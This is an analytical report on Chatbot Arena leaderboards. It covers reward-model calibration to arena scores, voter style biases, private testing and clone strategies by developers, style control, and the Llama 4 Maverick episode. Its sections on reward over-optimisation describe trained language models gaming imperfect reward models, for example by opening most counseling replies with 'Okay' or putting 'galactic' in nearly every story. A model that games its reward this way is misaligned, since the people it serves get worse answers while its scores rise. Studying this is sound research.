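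### The circular test and the voters' biases

Zhu and colleagues also repeated their comparison of rewards with arena scores after calibration. Skywork's mismatch degree on the original pair fell from 0.639 to 0.03. This drop shows only that the training worked. It is circular as evidence of quality, because the labels were chosen to produce that agreement.

The comparison is more informative for Qwen2-72B-Instruct and mistral-large-2402, which were not used in the calibration. Their win rates also moved closer to those from Arena, so the correction generalises beyond one pair. But because the test still uses Arena as the standard, it can't show whether the Arena scores were a good target.

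If voters favor longer or more heavily formatted answers, models that write them will have higher arena scores, and the offset can pass that preference on to the reward model. *RSI Arena* (2026), an experiment in which people voted on models trained by AI agents, suggests how large this effect can be. A comparison model from NVIDIA led a model trained by an agent called Astra by 93 points, but trailed it by 7 with style control. CHARM would aim for a 63% win rate for the NVIDIA model using the unadjusted scores and 49% using the style-controlled ones, so a developer who calibrated to the unadjusted scores would build most of the style effect into the labels. Style-controlled scores would keep out only the style features that were measured.

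Voters can also miss flaws in the work they compare. *DSArena* (2026) found that users of a platform for comparing AI data-analysis agents favored visually richer reports more often than AI judges did, while the judges gave more credit for formal validation and statistical support. Calibrating such a judge to the votes could make it better at predicting users' preferences but worse at detecting a faulty analysis. *DSArena* therefore suggests combining human preferences with automated checks.

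The 42% target is an average over what Arena's users ask, but CHARM applies it to prompts from a different source. Even if the voters were unbiased, the correct win rate on those prompts could differ from 42%.

Zhu and colleagues argue that calibration makes rewards less sensitive to style. They compared the average rewards for answers in three styles, from plain to elaborate. After calibration, the variance between the styles fell by about 20% for the better answers and 16% for the worse ones. The labels changed more. Emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in preferred answers as in rejected ones before calibration, and 0.61 times as often afterwards. For bold text, the ratio fell from about 1.25 to 0.87.

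These are reversals, so the new labels may have replaced a bias toward emojis with a bias against them. The ratio for length hardly changed (1.05 before, 1.06 after). The emoji and bold figures describe the training labels, not the behavior of the reward model trained on them.

RM-Bench tests this more directly, using hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and easy pairs, in which the better answer does. A reward model that gave less weight to style should improve on the hard pairs. Skywork improved on them from 47.5% to 49.3%, and FsfairX by half a point, but Mistral-RM, GRM and BTRM got worse. All five reward models improved on the easy pairs. Most of them seem to have become better at judging pairs in which style favours the better answer, rather than more resistant to style.

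### Learning from the votes themselves

An alternative to CHARM is to train the reward model on Arena's individual votes, as some developers do. When zolicsaki, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, asked InternLM about its data in *Great reward model, what dataset did you use to train?*, the developer replied that it had used part of a released set of Chatbot Arena conversations.

Zhu and colleagues tried this with Skywork and a public set of about 55,000 votes, with poor results. Skywork's RM-Bench average fell from 69.9 to 60.4, its safety score fell from 95.9 to 71.7, and its mismatch degree only fell to 0.459. They point out that public votes include few battles with small research models like the SimPO one, whereas an arena score combines evidence from many opponents. This was one training run on one dataset, so it doesn't show that votes make bad training data in general.

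In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Arena, describe an unreleased Arena reward model with 32 billion parameters, trained on more than five million preference pairs. Across four kinds of request, it predicted the winner in about 75% of 891 held-out battles without ties. The public reward model they used for comparison was right in about 62%, even though its series was trained on 26 million curated pairs, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). The public model was a quarter of the size, so the Arena votes may not explain the whole difference.

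The rewards from Arena's model also produced rankings of 18 language models in coding, maths and expert knowledge. These rankings matched Arena's vote-based public tables (correlations of 0.85 to 0.87) more closely than they matched rankings by correct answers on standard benchmarks (0.57 to 0.77). The public reward model's rankings had lower correlations with both, so training on votes didn't reduce agreement with the benchmarks here.

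Outsiders can't easily repeat this calibration. The latest public release available to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) has 135,634 votes on 53 models, all from April to July 2025.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard takes a third route. It trains a language model on the votes to read a prompt, x, and produce a Bradley–Terry strength for every model on the leaderboard. The predicted win rate then depends on the request:

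P(A beats B on x) = σ(θ_A(x) − θ_B(x)).

For example, Prompt-to-Leaderboard might give a model a 25% chance of winning on a geometry proof and a 60% chance on a birthday poem, where an ordinary leaderboard would give 42% for both. These predictions could be more precise targets for an offset. But Prompt-to-Leaderboard doesn't take the answers as input, so it would predict the same result however good the model's poem was. It can help choose a model, but it can't replace a reward model, which has to choose between answers from the same model during training.

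Its most natural use is in a router, and a router built this way reached first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. Arena's later router, Max, also took first place, with a score of 1500 according to Arena's *Introducing Max*, but the company describes it as on par with the leading models on benchmarks outside Arena. The gains from choosing a model for each prompt can be modest even on Arena. Arena's *Multimodal Max* reports that, in tests with images, sending 38% of prompts to models other than the usual favorite added 12 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 52%.

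When a reward model is used for training, its accuracy on single pairs of answers seems to matter most. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine reward models score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and used each set of scores to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Arena's users then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers. A reward model's accuracy on single pairs was the best predictor of how well its trained model did, with a correlation of up to 0.8. How well it reproduced the human ranking of language models had almost no correlation with the trained model's performance.

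This is a problem for CHARM, which corrects an average over many answers. Agreement on win rates between pairs of models, an intermediate measure, did have some predictive value in the experiment, so matching win rates has some use. The experiment also covered only nine reward models, too few for precise correlations. Still, the training run that used an earlier version of Skywork gained nothing over the starting model. There is also plenty of room for improvement on single votes. *WildReward* (2026) reports that the Skywork version Zhu and colleagues calibrated picks the human favorite only 62.2% of the time in LMArena's test for reward models.

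### Optimising hard against an imperfect reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, from 2022, is the classic demonstration of what hard optimisation does. Human votes would have been too expensive, so the experiment used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Smaller proxy reward models learned from its labels, and language models then trained on the proxies' scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, a pattern called reward over-optimisation.

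The paper also fitted curves to the gold score. When the developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in gold score is approximately

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The peak comes at d = α/(2β), after which more selection makes the answers worse. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, larger proxies and more training data reduce the problem without removing it.

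Recent models and training methods show the same pattern. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on rewards learned from human preferences, once for counseling and once for creative writing. Its score on a separate counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the reward kept rising. Its creative writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By then, about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

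A reward model that scores better on a benchmark may not train a better language model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared creative writing judges that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the less accurate judges trained language models to a higher peak rating. In one run with a reasoning judge, the language model's rating climbed to 803 and then dropped to 501. These ratings came from another AI judge rather than people, and a follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Even so, the result is a reason not to read too much into Skywork's 5.2 points on RM-Bench.

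Refitting the reward model to new answers reduces over-optimisation up to a point. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested this with small models and a gold reward model in place of voters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, most of all when the reward model trained on the data from all rounds so far. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the bad habits they had found, but the language model still exploited it. They had more success when a second language model looked for such habits during training and wrote penalties for them. With these penalties, the counseling score ended at 3.80.

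CHARM's own training test provides little evidence about hard optimisation. It used a fixed set of answers from two finished models, so Qwen could not search for answers that the calibrated reward overrates. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds over-optimisation with DPO too, so using that method doesn't rule the problem out. An offset fitted to GPT-4o-mini and the SimPO model also gives a developer no information about answers unlike either model's.

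A developer could then put the newly trained model on Arena and compare its win rate there with the one its rewards imply. A high mismatch degree would be a sign of over-optimisation, because a model that had learned to exploit the reward would win far fewer battles than expected. But this check would need many votes for each new model, and it would not detect any habit that the voters liked as much as the reward model did.

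## Do arena data and private tests raise a model's arena score?

A developer can optimize for Arena's voters without a reward model, either by training on conversations from Arena or by using private tests there to choose which version of a model to release. In April 2025, Singh and colleagues argued that both practices raise arena scores and that a few large companies gain the most from them. Arena disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Both practices very likely raise scores, but it is harder to tell by how much, and whether a gain that reflects real appeal to voters is a distortion.

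Both sides have a stake in the answer. Eight of the audit's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose Command and Aya models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the audit after an Aya model seemed to appear in fewer battles than its closed rivals. According to its FAQ, Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers, so the companies it ranks are also potential customers. It also relies on them for the unreleased models it lets users try.

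### How the audit found the private tests

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the records came from Arena's public releases, which leave out private tests. To find those tests, the researchers wrote a script that played 5,864 battles on the site between January and March 2025. It asked the models who they were, then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted only for ties. Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script shouldn't have affected the rankings.

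Besides the 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard, the script found 16 more on the image leaderboard. It also found ten unreleased models from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. Some of Arena's own experimental routers, for example, answered that they were ChatGPT. Four of the 27 Meta models also identified themselves only once or twice. But Arena did not dispute the Meta count in its reply.

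Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed policy that benefits a few preferred companies. Arena disputed this. It replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models on March 1, 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as Arena's systems could handle. It argued that large companies test more because they build more models. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had submitted private versions as experiments for the audit, and Singh and colleagues write that Cohere had never tested privately before.

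The audit has much better evidence that developers used private testing unequally than that Arena allowed it unequally. But developers can't benefit from a permission they don't know about. Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers could test several versions of a model, which suggests that its published rules had not made this clear. The promised sentence appears in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which a newer policy has since replaced. Private testing was common, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

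### Who receives the data

Developers that serve their own models see every prompt Arena sends them. At the time of the audit, a developer whose model ran on another company's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the battles involving that model. A developer therefore gets more data when its models appear in more battles or when it adds private versions. When Cohere went from one version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

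Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of Arena's data, compared with 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models. Arena objected to an earlier version of the open-source figure and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because Arena also counts open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, which have more restrictive licenses. The audit's shares for open-weight and fully open-source models, 29.7% and 8.9%, add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

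The audit also found large differences in sampling rates, the share of a day's battles in which a model appears. The highest rate for any model was 34% at both Google and OpenAI, but 3.3% at Reka, a small startup. These estimates are rough. OpenAI's comes from 34 appearances by GPT-4.5 in 100 battles on a single day, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 43%. Using each developer's highest rate also favors those with many models, but chance can't explain a tenfold difference.

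Arena says it shows the best models more often because this makes the site better for users. It reweights the votes, which keeps this from biasing the scores but doesn't change which developers receive the prompts. The policy can therefore measure models fairly and still give the leading developers more data to train on.

Developers also stop getting data from a model when Arena retires it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models hardly appeared in battles in March and April 2025, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the closed models and 88% of the open-weight ones.

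Retiring a model can also affect the scores. In the audit's simulation of four models, the mix of user requests changed halfway through, and one model was retired at that point. The final ranking differed from the ranking when all four models stayed. The same could happen on Arena, where the mix of requests also changes, but the simulation shows little about how often it would. This is because one simulated model beat another 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on the other, a much sharper reversal than two general-purpose models would normally show.

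### Training on arena data

Old prompts help a developer prepare for a live leaderboard because users often repeat prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number by an average of 20%, and 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word in January. The mix of prompts changes over longer periods, so recent data should be worth more than old data. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

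To measure how much arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Each copy trained for 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step. Arena battles supplied 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest came from a private collection covering instruction following, maths, code and several languages.

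They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 challenging English prompts that LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Chatbot Arena, selected from 200,000 user queries with an automatic pipeline. For each prompt, GPT-4o, rather than human voters, compared the copy's answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, to see how they did on questions unlike those in the arena.

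| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate against Llama on ArenaHard | Lead over Llama if these were arena votes | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 points | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 points | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 point | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and most of the gain came from the first 30%. Singh and colleagues describe this as a 112% relative gain, but this number depends heavily on the opponent. Against a model 205 points weaker than Llama, the same improvement would have raised the win rate from 50% to about 76%, a 53% relative gain.

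Arena replied that the experiment doesn't support any claim about its leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues defend the choice by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's human rankings. That correlation comes from comparing many different models, so it doesn't show that a change which raises one model's ArenaHard result by 205 points would have the same effect on human voters. AI judges and Arena's voters also disagree fairly often. Arena reports that its reward model for text predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5.

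The experiment is good evidence that arena data makes a small model better at requests like those on Arena, at least according to an AI judge. The 205 points shouldn't be read as arena points. A live test could settle whether arena data raises a model's arena score, and it would need fairly few battles. In the experiment with nine reward models, LMArena collected an average of 2,032 battles for each trained model, enough to measure a score with a standard error of about 8 points. Neither side reported such a test for arena data.

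Singh and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they didn't tune the training and believe some closed developers may have five to ten times as much arena data. They also point out that a developer can benefit from the conversations without training on them, for example by using them to decide how much of its other data should be code or maths. But companies with popular chatbots already have huge numbers of conversations with their own users, so arena data may add less for them than it did for a small model with none.

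The MMLU results are weaker evidence of overfitting than the audit suggests. Scores fell by 2.1 points with 30% arena data but by only 0.6 points with 70%, so they didn't fall steadily as arena data increased. The training budget was fixed, so adding arena data also meant removing other examples, including maths and code. Fine-tuning on conversations also wouldn't normally teach a model much of the factual knowledge that MMLU tests. The results do show that the gain didn't carry over to multiple-choice questions. To find out whether the gain was specific to Arena, the researchers would have needed to test the copies on open-ended requests from people who don't use Arena.

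Part of the gain could also be a real improvement in helpfulness. Arena battles contain answers from models much stronger than a 7-billion-parameter one. A small model that learns to imitate them could become more helpful in general, which would raise its ArenaHard score.

### The best of ten

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. Each version's score is its true appeal to Arena's voters plus an error from the limited number of votes. With about 4,800 votes per version, the standard error is 5 points.

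If the ten versions are identical copies, their scores differ only by luck. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring copy gains about 8 points (1.54 × 5). A score based only on new votes would, on average, equal the true value.

Now suppose the versions' true scores differ, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(30² + 5²), or 30.4, and the best version scores about 47 points above the average. True appeal accounts for 30²/(30² + 5²), or 97%, of this lead, so about 46 points remain when fresh votes replace the old ones. That is more than the 34 points between first and fifteenth place on Arena's table in November 2026.

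| Versions tested | Gain from luck among identical copies, removed by fresh votes | Gain that lasts when true scores spread by 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 17 points |
| 10 | 8 points | 46 points |
| 27 | 10 points | 59 points |
| 50 | 11 points | 67 points |

The two sides got such different numbers because they calculated different columns of this table. Singh and colleagues simulated versions with different true scores and found that testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points, which implies a spread of about 27 points. A summary elsewhere in their paper gives about 100 points for ten versions, which doesn't match their simulation. Arena simulated identical copies, starting from real arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

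The audit and Arena roughly agree on how much luck adds to the top score among identical copies of a model. The estimate in an appendix to the audit is 17.7 points for 50 copies with 3,000 votes each. It comes from multiplying the standard error by √(2 ln N) for N copies, an approximation that runs somewhat high. The exact average for the same error is about 14 points, not far from Arena's 11.

Arena's main objection to the larger number was that the audit's choice of spread was arbitrary. This is fair, since the gain is proportional to the spread and nobody outside the companies knows how much their versions differ. A developer could gain a lot by deliberately varying tone, length and formatting between versions, but will gain very little if the versions are nearly identical.

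Cohere's own tests on Arena provide a little real data. In March 2025 it submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, and it was right that the gap was ordinary noise. With errors of about 11 points on each score, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. But four other models scored between the two copies, so ordinary noise can move a model several places in the published ranking.

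Cohere also submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in its internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. This 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference in appeal. This is only one pair, but the result suggests that a spread of 20 or 30 points among finalists is plausible.

Arena doesn't regard lasting gains as a problem. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". If a developer finds a version that voters prefer and releases it, users get a model they like more and the leaderboard correctly reflects this. Singh and colleagues reply with a simulation in which one company's models are weaker on average than a rival's. The weaker company tests many versions privately, the rival submits only one, and the weaker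 company ends up ahead.

Arena's argument is stronger if the question is which of two released models voters prefer, because the leaderboard gets that right in the simulation. But it would mislead someone, such as an investor, who used it to judge which company builds better models. Unequal testing can also hurt users, because the rival may never have discovered that it had a version they would have liked even more.

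For Arena's defense to hold, the developer must also release the version it tested, which Meta didn't do with Llama 4, and what appeals to Arena's voters must be useful to other people. If appeal and usefulness have a correlation of 0.5 among a developer's versions, picking the most appealing of ten raises usefulness by only 0.77 standard deviations, half the gain in appeal.

### Why clones help, and a way to stop them

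A developer can benefit from luck without private tests by releasing several near-identical models, letting Arena rank them all and advertising whichever comes out highest. Hays and colleagues at MIT study this strategy under conditions favorable to Arena. They assume that every vote is honest and that the Bradley–Terry model describes the voters perfectly.

If ten developers each submit one model of equal quality, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them submits five copies of its model, the ranking has 14 models and that developer's chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. With n developers, one of which submits k copies, that developer's chance is k/(k + n − 1), which approaches 100% as k grows.

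Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect, because each copy gets its own draw of votes. A clone is also a new opponent for every other model, which can move the fitted scores up or down. They prove that this side effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. The benefit of the extra draw then outweighs the side effect for any model that has a reasonable chance, but no certainty, of winning a leaderboard its developer cares about.

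The researchers simulated new votes, treating Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true scores. On the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and conversations with several turns, adding one clone raised some models by about eight places on average. These leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and many of the models had almost the same score. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair. The very best and very worst models hardly gained on any leaderboard, so cloning mostly helps models in the middle, where scores are close together.

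Under their proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer ranks its own models. The leaderboard fits the scores as usual, then gives each model the lowest of its own score and the scores of the models its developer ranked above it.

Suppose a developer submits two copies and ranks copy A above copy B. If A scores 1480 and B scores 1496, the rule lowers B's score to 1480. If the scores are reversed, nothing changes. Either way, the developer's best score is A's, and B can't raise it because the developer had to rank the copies before seeing the votes. The same rule would remove the 8-point gain from ten identical copies.

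The rule can't remove the side effect of adding a new opponent, so Hays and colleagues prove an approximate result. They measure a developer's success on a scale from 0 to 1 by adding up its chances of winning each leaderboard it cares about, weighted by importance. With s votes per pair of models, submitting anything other than one copy of each distinct model can raise this measure by at most an amount proportional to 1/√s, so four times as many votes would halve the limit. The proof doesn't specify the constant, so the limit for Arena can't be calculated from it. In the simulations, the gains from cloning averaged about zero under the new rule, although some models still rose by up to two places.

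You-Rank-We-Rank can also make the scores more accurate, because developers know things about their own models that the votes don't yet show. If every developer ranks its models correctly, the largest error in any score can't increase. In simulations where developers ranked their models imperfectly, the final order was closer to the true order than under Arena's current method, unless their mistakes were very large.

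But developers may have reasons to rank their models dishonestly. A company might have a strong closed model that has no chance of leading the overall table and a slightly weaker open-weight model that could lead its category. If the company honestly ranks the closed model higher, an unlucky score for that model would lower the open-weight model's score too. Hays and colleagues suggest correcting scores separately within each leaderboard, which removes this incentive but can put the same two models in different orders on different leaderboards. Another variant ignores the developer's ranking when the votes clearly separate two models.

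A patient developer could also get around the basic rule by submitting clones one at a time, putting each new one at the top of its list until one scored well by chance. The authors leave this case to future work.

You-Rank-We-Rank wouldn't affect the 46 points from real differences. It recommends private testing as a way for developers to learn how to rank their own models, as long as the public score uses only fresh votes. Vote manipulation is a different problem because it relies on dishonest votes rather than luck or selection. Fleisig and colleagues found that it could raise a model by up to 20 places in a public set of arena votes.

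### Arena's present rules on private tests

Under Arena's current policy, developers can still test several unreleased versions at once, subject to capacity, and can withdraw a version before it has enough votes for a score. But Arena won't pause or stop a test of a public model once it has begun. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only, so up to 80% could include an unreleased model.

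If a developer releases a version that it has tested anonymously, Arena labels the score preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Arena introduced the label on September 18, 2025, according to its changelog. In its reply to the audit, Arena had promised to label scores only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, so the current policy is broader. Arena had also promised a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes, but the current policy gives no number.

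Arena also doesn't specify in the policy whether it drops the private votes from the calculation once the fresh ones arrive. If it keeps them, the fresh votes reduce the gain from luck but don't remove it. In the example of ten identical copies, the 8-point gain would fall to 4 points after another 4,800 votes, and to less than 1 point after 43,000. Arena can leave out old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward.

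Arena now also requires a developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's official release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

Arena did not adopt the audit's two main proposals, to publish the score of every version tested and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time. It does now publish a list of retired models. Its policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), mentioned extra battles for new and leading models, but the current version mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". An earlier policy also set a 20% limit on the votes Arena would share with the developer of an unreleased model, while the current one sets no limit on the conversation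 data it shares.

A limit on private tests would also be less effective now than in 2025. AutoEval, the reward-model scoring that Arena launched in July 2026, can rank a new model in under an hour without any new votes, so a developer could use it to choose among many versions before a live test. The best of 1,000 versions is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. If the versions' scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, a perfect predictor of votes would let the developer gain about 97 points before its first live test. AutoEval isn't perfect, and it may be worse at separating versions of one model than models from different companies. But this selection would not appear in a list of private tests, even if Arena published every score on it.

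## Do the loops push models toward one style of answer?

A developer who chooses among ten versions of a model by their Arena scores is partly choosing a writing style. Checking which of two answers is right can take an Arena voter several minutes, or require knowledge the voter doesn't have, but anyone can quickly see which answer is longer, tidier or friendlier. If these qualities win votes, reward models trained on the votes will learn to score them highly, and private tests will favor the versions whose answers have them.

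There is good evidence that style wins votes. The evidence that this has changed the models is weaker, because developers change many things from one model to the next, and models could sound alike for reasons unrelated to voting.

### What wins votes besides content

Arena's team has published two estimates of how much style adds to an answer's chance of winning. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) covered length and three kinds of markdown, the simple code chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone, using a language model to sort each answer's tone into five classes. The coefficients below are on the Bradley–Terry strength scale, before conversion to arena points.

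| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.003 |

Length matters far more than any other feature in the table. If LMSYS normalized its features in the usual way, by dividing by the standard deviation, an advantage of one standard deviation in length adds 43 arena points. That raises a model's chance of beating an otherwise equal model from 50% to 56%.

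Formatting seems to matter more when length is left out of the fit. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 without length and fell to 0.031 once LMSYS included it. Long answers tend to have more lists, so most of the apparent appeal of lists was due to length, or to whatever makes answers long.

Emoji made practically no difference, although people often cite them as a way to win votes. A warm tone helped a little. The effect of tone looks much bigger in the raw results, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 98 points. But those win rates don't control for length or the models' strength. Chen and colleagues began their study because recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. Recent models also tend to be better, so part of the 64% probably comes from newer models beating older ones.

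Neither analysis measured citations or flattery. The "very positive" class includes highly encouraging answers, so it probably overlaps with flattery, but a cheerful answer can still correct a user's mistake.

### Style control

Style control adds these features to the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …),

where a and b are the models' strengths, each z measures a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the coefficient for that feature. For length, z is a normalized version of

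(length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (length of A's answer + length of B's answer).

Dividing by the sum expresses the difference as a share of the two answers' combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

For a simple example, suppose A and B meet in 1,000 battles, and count length only as longer (z = +1) or shorter (z = −1). A writes the longer answer in 800 battles and wins 440 of them, or 55%. B writes the longer answer in the other 200, and A wins 86 of those, or 43%. A has won 526 battles in all, so the ordinary fit puts it 18 points ahead. With style control, the strengths and the length coefficient have to satisfy

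(a − b) + γ = ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.201

(a − b) − γ = ln(0.43/0.57) = −0.282.

Adding the equations gives a − b = −0.041, and subtracting them gives γ = 0.241, close to Arena's real coefficient for length. With length accounted for, A trails B by 7 points. A led the ordinary ranking only because it wrote the longer answer four times out of five.

Some models moved a long way when LMSYS adjusted its rankings for length and markdown in August 2024. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first. Most of Opus's disadvantage came from its plain formatting. It rose to 8th when LMSYS controlled only for markdown, but to just 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length.

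Other leaderboards have adopted the method too, including the one in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

### Where style control goes wrong

The adjustment covers only the features someone has measured. If voters like flattery, humor or a confident tone, and the regression has no term for these, a model that uses them keeps the votes it gains from them. Arena can add more terms, as Chen and colleagues did for emoji and tone, but a developer who wants a high style-controlled score can then work on the features the regression still leaves out.

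Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it longer but may also make it better. If voters choose the answer for its reasoning, the regression still attributes part of the win to length, and a model that is usually thorough loses points. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials to separate the effects of style and quality. A trial could, for example, show voters the same answer with and without headings to measure their effect directly.

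Another problem is that each feature has a single coefficient for all requests, even though a numbered list suits a recipe better than a letter of condolence. Tone is an even clearer case. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Chen and colleagues suggest this is because some users ask for negativity, with requests such as "Roast me". A model that insults such a user is following instructions, so an adjustment for tone would wrongly count part of its success as bias.

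Style control can't detect a change that all the models share. If every model doubled the length of its answers, the proportional difference between any two answers would stay the same, so the scores wouldn't move, with or without style control. To find out whether models are drifting toward longer or warmer answers, someone would have to give the same prompts to several generations of models and measure the answers directly.

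The coefficient for length was 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, so a longer answer still had about the same advantage. The coefficient should have dropped toward zero or below if models had grown so long-winded that voters were tired of it. The two fits used different sets of features, and some of the advantage may come from better content. But a developer looking at these numbers in 2025 would have had no reason to make answers shorter.

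### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a company tuning a model for Arena's voters is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released on April 5, 2025. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version". That score put the experimental version in second place, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The model that people could download was a different one. Meta's materials described the arena version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), which credits TechCrunch with the first report. Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to test the public version. Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that "we experiment with all types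 of custom variants" and called the arena entry a chat-optimized version that "also performs well on LMArena".

The published battles showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). With style control on, the experimental version of Llama 4 fell from second place to fifth. The public version entered the leaderboard in 32nd place.

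Meta's Mark Zuckerberg later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top". He also said that optimizing too much for tests like Arena had "led us astray", because it hadn't produced the best product or the most usage in Meta's apps. He had an obvious interest in playing down a leaderboard on which his released model ranked badly, but this is an unusually direct admission that a large developer could successfully tune a model to win Arena votes.

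It's tempting to read the fall from 2nd to 32nd as the size of the style effect, but there are several reasons not to:

- Meta hasn't published how the training of the two versions differed. The experimental one may also have been better at understanding requests or at keeping a conversation going, which users could reasonably value.
- Removing the effect of the measured style features cost the experimental version only three places. If length and formatting were the whole story, it should have fallen much further. The rest of its appeal came from something else, whether unmeasured style or real quality.
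- Ranks exaggerate differences in a crowded table. The Decoder notes that the scores of neighboring models often differed only marginally.
- If Meta picked the best of its 27 private test versions, a little of the 1417 was luck.

We also can't tell from the scores how much of the experimental version's rating came from style. It had 1307 points in the style-controlled table, 110 fewer than in the ordinary one, but the two tables were fitted separately, and Bradley–Terry strengths are only defined relative to others in the same fit.

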